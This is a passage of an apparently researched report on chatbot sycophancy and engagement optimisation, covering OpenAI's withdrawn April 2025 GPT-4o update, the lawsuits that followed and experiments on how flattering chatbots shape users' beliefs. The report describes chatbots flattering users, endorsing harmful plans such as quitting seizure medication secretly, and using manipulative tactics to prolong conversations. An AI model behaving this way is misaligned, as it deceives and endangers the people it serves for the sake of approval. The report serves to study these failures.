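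The promise of one more thing is the most worrying result for engagement optimisation because it produced the most extra messages without making people more inclined to quit. A company that selected for conversation length would therefore tend to keep this tactic, and might not see a problem in its retention figures. Begging and grabbing would be more likely to drive users away.

People reported those intentions after reading a single imaginary exchange, and the tactic may become less effective with repetition. A later summary of the research, the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, says people are less likely to continue out of curiosity when they sense an intent to manipulate them.

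None of this shows that engagement optimisation caused the apps' behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues say that it could come from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they also talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be clingy. Chai had published its methods for lengthening conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, which does not fit easily with the simplest explanation, that optimisation caused the behaviour. However, Chai's 2023 paper does not show how the company trained the models that De Freitas and colleagues tested two years later.

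### What product tests leave unanswered

A randomised product test is strong evidence that a new version changed what people did, because the groups are otherwise alike. It is weaker evidence about why, since the new version may differ from the old one in tone, knowledge and features all at once. It also covers only the test period, which was a month for Chai's retention trial, a week for the tests of Meta's characters and about two days for those of Ash.

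The companies also leave out details that outsiders would need to judge the results. Meta removed the numbers from its graph of predicted and actual hearts, and did not say exactly which activity its main measure of depth counts. Readers see only a few replies, mostly chosen to illustrate tone or obvious failures, so they cannot check whether the advice became worse.

Meta trained three versions of the same model that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded hearts. The most useful missing test would give all three the same questions from users with mistaken beliefs, and the same accounts of quarrels in which the user was at fault. If sycophancy rose with the weight on hearts, that would be direct evidence that real users' approval had caused it. The test would be fairly easy to run because it would not require any new users, but Meta has not published one.

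## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its aftermath

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of sycophancy in a live product, because OpenAI published two explanations and many of its employees later talked to reporters. These accounts are detailed enough to trace the decision from training to release, but not to establish exactly what caused the flattery.

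### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its chatbot. Staff test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

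The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, changed ChatGPT's memory (which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations) and brought in more recent training data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it generally did.

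Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As a hypothetical example of how that can happen, suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.3 points higher than agreement, and each of three changes raises the score for agreement by 0.15 points relative to corrections. If the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, idealised training at an optimisation pressure of β = 4 gives these results.

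| Changes included | Reward gap | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 11% |
| One | −0.15 | 19% |
| Two | 0 | 30% |
| Three | +0.15 | 44% |

A team that tested one change alone would find that training still made the model less sycophantic than at the start, because training makes it more sycophantic only when the changes are combined.

OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

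### The evidence before release

OpenAI checked the new version in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

None of the offline tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the approval process. Tests for sycophancy were already available, since Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had published some in 2022.

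The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and their patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The test could therefore confirm that the training had worked as intended, but it was a poor way to check whether the goal of the training was a good one.

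The remaining evidence came from expert testers, whose concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds much to this account. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

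Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

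OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the employees described a discussion devoted to it. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew. OpenAI also listed "usage patterns" among its test measures but did not say that HH brought people back more often.

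In the replies that the *Times* printed, OpenAI disputed what the story of HH implied about its motives but did not deny the story itself. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and that the company tracked return visits because they show that the product is "useful enough to come back to".

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The company expected users to find the change subtle, so it published little about what was new.

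Users noticed at once. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which can do more damage than compliments.

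On Sunday night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

The reaction is hard to reconcile with the A/B test, in which people liked HH. Perhaps the people who complained were unlike the average user, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest when they say that the company's "most vocal users" hated it. People can also prefer a warm answer in a single comparison but tire of such answers over a week. Public ridicule may also have made people notice flattery they would otherwise have enjoyed. OpenAI has not published the figures that might distinguish these explanations, such as how the same users' ratings changed from day to day.

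The rollback did not remove sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go further back because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to test new versions for sycophancy before approving them, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results were good, and to invite volunteers to try some versions early. It also said it had underestimated how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

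### What the update can reveal about cause

The sequence of events is good evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The behaviour became much more obvious when OpenAI released the update (HH), and the company's own monitoring confirmed the complaints. A change in public mood could not by itself explain why the model praised bad ideas, such as a plan for soggy cereal.

It is much harder to say which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI changed feedback, memory and data together, and its explanation says only that each "may have played a part". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The direct way to check would be to train the same model again without each change in turn, including the thumbs-up reward, and measure sycophancy each time. OpenAI may have done something like this,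 but it has published no results.

Selection is another possible cause. OpenAI picked HH from several candidates partly because users preferred it and came back to it more often. This is best-of-N applied to whole models, as on the public leaderboards. It could have favoured the most flattering candidate even if none had been trained on thumbs-up ratings. The case therefore supports the view that users' approval contributed to the problem, but it doesn't show whether that happened through training, selection or both.

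Earlier versions of GPT-4o had also been trained on user approval. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to passages quoted in a blog post by ziyunli. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Comparing GPT-4o before and after the rollback therefore means comparing a model with more approval training to one with less.

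Two of the reported problems began before HH, so the April update could not have started them, although GG or still earlier versions may have contributed. Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them, and the wave of "awakened" personas that Lopez documented began in early April.

A single failure also can't show how often approval training fails. Meta tested its models on users' heart reactions and engagement without a public scandal on this scale, and other companies may have withdrawn flattering versions before outsiders saw them. People know about HH because its flattery was conspicuous, and a version half as flattering might have passed the same checks and stayed in use.

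### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says that it does not judge success by clicks or time spent, and cares more about whether people finish what they came to do. It says a shorter visit is often a sign that the product worked. It also considers whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people to keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them.

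Return visits may be a safer measure than conversation length, for the reasons given in the comparison with medical remedies, but HH had done well on them too. A test of return visits has to run long enough for disappointed users to stop coming back. It also counts users who return for flattery the same as those who return for useful help. OpenAI said in its August statement that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details.

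Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that tracking how often people used the chatbot was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in early 2023, because its researchers were used to judging a system by how impressive it was. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success at the company.

### Pressure to grow

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

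Making the model cleverer may no longer have been enough to meet such goals. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that some employees had noticed that gains in the underlying model's intelligence during 2025 didn't make usage surge, as big improvements had in earlier years. If the existing model can already answer most people's questions, a friendlier manner may win their loyalty more easily than better reasoning.

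In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe the decision as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. His memo asked staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and called for better use of user signals, the kind of data that had made GPT-4o popular. An Associated Press report in Newsday lists speed, reliability and personalisation among the other priorities.

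This does not mean that OpenAI set out to bring back flattery. User signals can teach a model to stop giving slow, evasive or badly organised answers, and by then the company had tests for sycophancy. But OpenAI had blamed the same type of signal for the April update, and it was now turning to user signals under pressure to grow.

Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. The company delayed its advertising plans because of the code red, Fortune (2025) reported, then announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. By June it had extended a self-service tool for advertisers to the UK, according to MediaPost, while weekly users remained at the company's previous figure of 900 million.

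Advertising strengthens the financial case for longer conversations, because an extra message from someone who sees advertisements can bring in money, while one from a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee uses computing power without adding revenue. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent and said advertisements would not influence its answers. No one has published a test comparing the model's behaviour before and after the advertisements arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the new incentive has had any effect.

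### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people objected that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back, as Heath noted the following week in his interview with Turley, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. In October Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including "friendly" and "candid".

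The protests resumed in early 2026, after OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users signed petitions and filled the comments on a live interview with Altman. This time OpenAI retired the model as planned.

The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day amounted to several hundred thousand people, and by then only subscribers could select it in ChatGPT. The figure doesn't show what they valued. Some praised the model's imagination or skill at role-play, which are unrelated to sycophancy, while others described a companion who always took their side.

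In April, OpenAI withdrew the update within four days because of a large public reaction against its flattery. In August, it restored a model that it had replaced partly for safety reasons, because a smaller group of intensely attached users protested. Anyone who trains a model on user feedback has to decide whose feedback counts, and the most attached users may supply a disproportionate share of it.

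### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters look for serious cases, so this count can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

One of the dead was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release of HH. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Sycophancy* (2026), published by the Italian trade magazine Digitalic in July 2026, described the case as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it denies causing his death. It said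 in a court filing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation, according to the Associated Press, was that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The warnings would have come before the model's first release in May 2024, so they are separate from the discussion about HH.

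State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida filed in June, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving parents and other customers by telling them its product was safe when it was not. The states cite the sycophancy of some models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, raise engagement and create dependence.

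The states could therefore win without proving that OpenAI optimised for engagement, since a court might find the safety claims misleading regardless of what made the chatbot unsafe. They could also lose their deception claims even if the model was badly sycophantic. Internal documents disclosed during the litigation may reveal more about the causes of sycophancy than a verdict would, especially any that compare the candidates for the April update.

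OpenAI responded that it has built protections for young people and wants rules that cover the whole industry. It told the Associated Press that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or practical tasks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. If 98 teenagers in 100 spend ten minutes a day and the other two spend four hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

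Families and governments continue to sue OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, a report by the newsletter Platformer, counted dozens of private suits by October, as well as one from British Columbia. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, alleged that GPT-4o had drawn up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). California's suit in November concerns safeguards in AI development rather than design meant to please users. Around the start of December, families were still trying to establish in a San Francisco court whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible at all, and their claims about how its design caused harm remained allegations.

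### Companion apps and the law

The legal argument about engaging chatbot design began with Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that it had designed its chatbots to make children dependent on them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

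The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm to children, among other things. The commission can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be valuable because they cover internal measures that companies leave out of their published product tests.

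Legislators have so far regulated what a companion chatbot must tell its users more than how developers may train it. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and also requires operators to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. An early draft of the Californian bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

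## What pleasing answers do to users, and how users rate them

The families and states suing OpenAI say flattering chatbots harmed their users. Experiments can show how flattery affects more typical users by giving some people agreeable answers and others different ones. The best-known are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who published an extended version of their research on personal quarrels in *Science* in March 2026.

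### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with human advisers. They took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Their main result is that AI endorsed users' actions or plans "49% more often" than humans did.

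The 49% figure is in percentage points. Among answers that took a clear position, humans endorsed the user in 39% and the models in 87% on average, a gap of 48 points and more than twice the human rate. According to Stanford (2026), the researchers' university, the 49% also covers 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human figure was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts with that verdict. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the combined figure has to be a difference in points.

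*Science*'s summary adds that this included cases of deception, illegality and other harms. The evidence for this is mainly a third set, of 6,560 statements, including one about a plan to forge a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear position, but the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

The advice figures leave out most of the answers, because human judges could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Counts in an earlier version of the paper allow those answers to be included.

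| Answer to a request for advice | Humans | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declined to endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Neutral, or endorsed it only implicitly | 68% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as humans did and criticised them about a sixth as often. Less frequent criticism accounts for at least as much of the 48-point gap as more frequent endorsement.

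The share of Reddit posters the models sided with ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then preregistered their main analyses and ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel for which Reddit users had blamed the poster. One poster had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read a reply saying that he had done nothing wrong and that it was natural to share joyful news, while others read that he had been inconsiderate. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

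Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table compares those who received agreement with those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
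| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. This may be because the agreeable chatbot in the live experiment rarely asked users to consider the other person's view.

A warm tone made no clear difference to these judgements. People thought less of a reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Personality, age and experience with AI hardly changed the results, so the effect is not confined to unusually gullible people.

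The comparison group is the main weakness. The researchers instructed the live experiment's other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore can't show whether agreement raised people's confidence or condemnation lowered it. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous quarrels, in which either side might have been right, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

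*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports an experiment that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one rather than a critical one. The 1,099 participants each had a single conversation about a conflict. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the other person, and the sycophantic chatbot's users were no less inclined to take that person's perspective. This suggests that much of the difference in the quarrel study came from the critical replies.

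Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot may leave people nearly as sure of themselves as a flattering one, and the lack of a difference between the two would not show that either is harmless. Settling this would require measuring people's views before and after the conversation.

### Political opinions and self-image

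*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations about politics with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

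The researchers separated a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided presentation of facts from its validation of the user. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove much of the flattery and still leave users with a distorted picture of the evidence. A chatbot that presented both sides might remain pleasant without hardening anyone's opinions.

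Participants judged the sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased and the disagreeable ones to be highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in the comments people wrote after discussing their quarrels with a chatbot. About 7% of the people it had agreed with said, unprompted, that it was objective or fair, compared with 8% of those it had criticised. People who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its agreement.

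### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Several models show that good reasoning doesn't protect people from believing a flattering chatbot. The models use an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who adjusts every belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes one such model, in which even this person falls into "delusional spiraling". The user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also endorses.

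Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being right, and believes that the chatbot agrees with 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. Each agreement triples the odds, so three separate agreements raise the user's confidence from 10% to 75%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement contains no information, and the user's confidence should still be 10%. The user reasoned correctly but underestimated how often the chatbot agrees.

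Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a less obvious case in which the chatbot supplies evidence. A user sees initial data $d_0$, which gives each possible explanation $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. The user picks an explanation $h^*$ according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would answer with an example drawn from the real world. A sycophantic chatbot gives an example $d_1$ drawn as if $h^*$ were true, but the user treats it as if it came from the real world.

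One can then work out the user's new belief in any explanation $h$, averaged over the explanations the user might have picked and the examples the chatbot might have given:

$$\sum_{d_1} \underbrace{\frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)}}_{\text{new belief in } h} \;\underbrace{\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)}_{\text{chance of seeing } d_1} = p(h \mid d_0)$$

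The chance of seeing each example equals the denominator in the formula for the new belief, so the two cancel. What remains adds up to the old belief, so on average people who consult the sycophantic chatbot learn nothing.

Individuals still become more certain. Suppose the initial data make a true explanation 70% likely and a false one 30% likely. About 70% of users tell the chatbot the true explanation, and the other 30% tell it the false one. After enough matching examples, users in both groups are almost sure of the explanation they gave. The average belief in the truth is still 70%, whereas with an unbiased chatbot nearly everyone would have come to believe the true explanation.

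This can happen without wishful thinking by the user. A user who knew that the chatbot chose examples to fit their belief would ignore the examples and remain 70% sure. Real users may do better than the ideal Bayesian if they grow suspicious, or worse if they also enjoy hearing that they are right.

### Finding the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", and test it only with examples that fit. In Batista and Griffiths's version, all three numbers had to be even.

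The 557 participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw three numbers, proposed a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. If a participant guessed "up by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. Both sets obey the true rule, so neither chatbot gave false information.

| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
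|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot performed about as badly as the one told to confirm guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, although only about one in 17 found the rule. Many more people found it when given random numbers, and most of those who still failed had reason to doubt their guesses.

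Some of the differences are less certain. The gap in discoveries between the confirming and contradicting groups was small enough to be due to chance. More people in the random group also left before giving a final confidence rating, which may distort that group's results somewhat.

A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about the numbers. In that group 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate for the uninstructed chatbot, although this difference may also be due to chance. Praise alone evidently did not make people less likely to find the rule. As in the political experiments, what mattered was which evidence people saw.

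It is debatable whether the uninstructed chatbot was being sycophantic. A user who proposes a rule and asks for more numbers might seem to want numbers that fit it. Batista and Griffiths accept this as one explanation, alongside training on human ratings. The result for the user is the same either way, but a developer would need to know which explanation is right to fix the problem.

The puzzle also had no personal importance for anyone. People hold political and religious beliefs more firmly than a guess about even numbers, so three rounds of examples might change those beliefs less. But conversations about politics and religion can go on for months.

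*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined conversations of that kind. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by calling an insight the sort of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". They often restated what the user had said in a more ambitious form, which resembles the model's spiral except that here the chatbot supplies the bolder version. They sometimes dismissed evidence against an idea. But the researchers had selected conversations that went wrong, so these logs can't show how often such talk leads to delusion.

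### What happens in ordinary conversations

To estimate how common serious problems are, researchers need a large sample not selected for bad outcomes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment", in which a conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act in ways that do not reflect their values.

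AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. After conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as technical help, were filtered out, a Claude model graded the rest for their potential for each kind of distortion. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70 for each kind. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

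Some of the serious cases involved sycophancy, with Claude emphatically agreeing that a user was being persecuted or had some exalted identity. In others, Claude passed moral judgement on somebody it knew only from the user's account, or wrote a complete message to a partner that the user appeared to send word for word. A chatbot can take over a user's decision in this way without flattering them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic concluded reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because the problem arises from how the user and the chatbot behave together.

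Users rated conversations with greater potential for disempowerment more favourably than usual. Approval fell below the normal level when users appeared to have acted on a value judgement from Claude or taken an action it had supplied, and some users wrote that they regretted sending a message that didn't sound like them. Approval stayed high when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it.

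As with ineffective remedies, users may turn against advice only when they can see it has failed. Thumbs-up data would then penalise some bad advice, if users came back to rate it, but would still reward the false beliefs.

The study measured potential for harm and could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the conversation. Few users rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. The researchers also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time. People may have begun to bring Claude more personal problems, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean Claude was getting worse.

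### Do users want sycophancy?

If people want agreement, a company that provides it can say it is giving customers what they asked for. The quarrel experiments suggest that people do want it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality and put more trust in the chatbot that gave them. In the political experiments, people chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

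These choices only show that people prefer agreement to opposition. Few people would enjoy eight rounds with a chatbot that condemns whatever they did. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a better range of options. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance, while about 45% chose one of the other two.

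People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers had a second model remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may have made it colder than a good human adviser. Some people may therefore have chosen the sycophantic chatbot for its warmth rather than its sycophancy.

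Evidence that users dislike sycophancy comes mainly from studies in which the flattery is easy to see. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot less the more it fawned. They rated the flattering chatbot 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the challenging one. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the flattering chatbot would be higher than one of the challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. But participants were only reading the conversations, and flattery is probably easier to notice when it is addressed to someone else.

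A friendly manner can also make agreement look suspicious. In the first quarrel experiment, agreement raised people's belief in the AI's moral integrity by about 0.6 points when the AI replied in a machine-like style, but by almost nothing when it sounded like a close friend. Users can dislike honest answers too. The Decoder cites former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin's account that developers deliberately trained a chatbot to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

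*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, by Kazi Noshin and colleagues, examines what people say when no researcher has asked them. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users complained that compliments wasted their time. Some had tested the chatbot by proposing a deliberately bad business plan, pretending to be the other person in a dispute, or asking a rival model the same question.

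Other users in the same forum valued the affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. For someone with no one else to talk to, a chatbot's reassurance may be worth having even if excessive. But some users worried that these people were the most likely to become dependent on it. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction.

The forum posts can't show which group is larger, because the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy and so mostly found people who had already noticed it. People who take every compliment at face value have no reason to complain. Users' memories of particular versions may also be unreliable. One person praised the April release of GPT-4o as objective, but that month OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered people.

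### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

To test whether the appeal of sycophancy lasts, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics chosen because flattery would be risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Over time, users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and felt better after using it than users of the other two did. They felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory between conversations. The neutral chatbot's users also felt more understood over time, but the increase was smaller.

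By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. These users were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70. However, they spent no less time with others, and the groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility.

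These effects are small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the satisfaction result needs confirmation. They argue that the chatbot raised people's standard for feeling understood. A friend who has to ask three questions before grasping the problem may then seem slow. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort.

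The sycophantic chatbot left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one did. This again suggests that the large effects on conviction in the quarrel study partly reflect how people respond to criticism.

### Intending to return and returning

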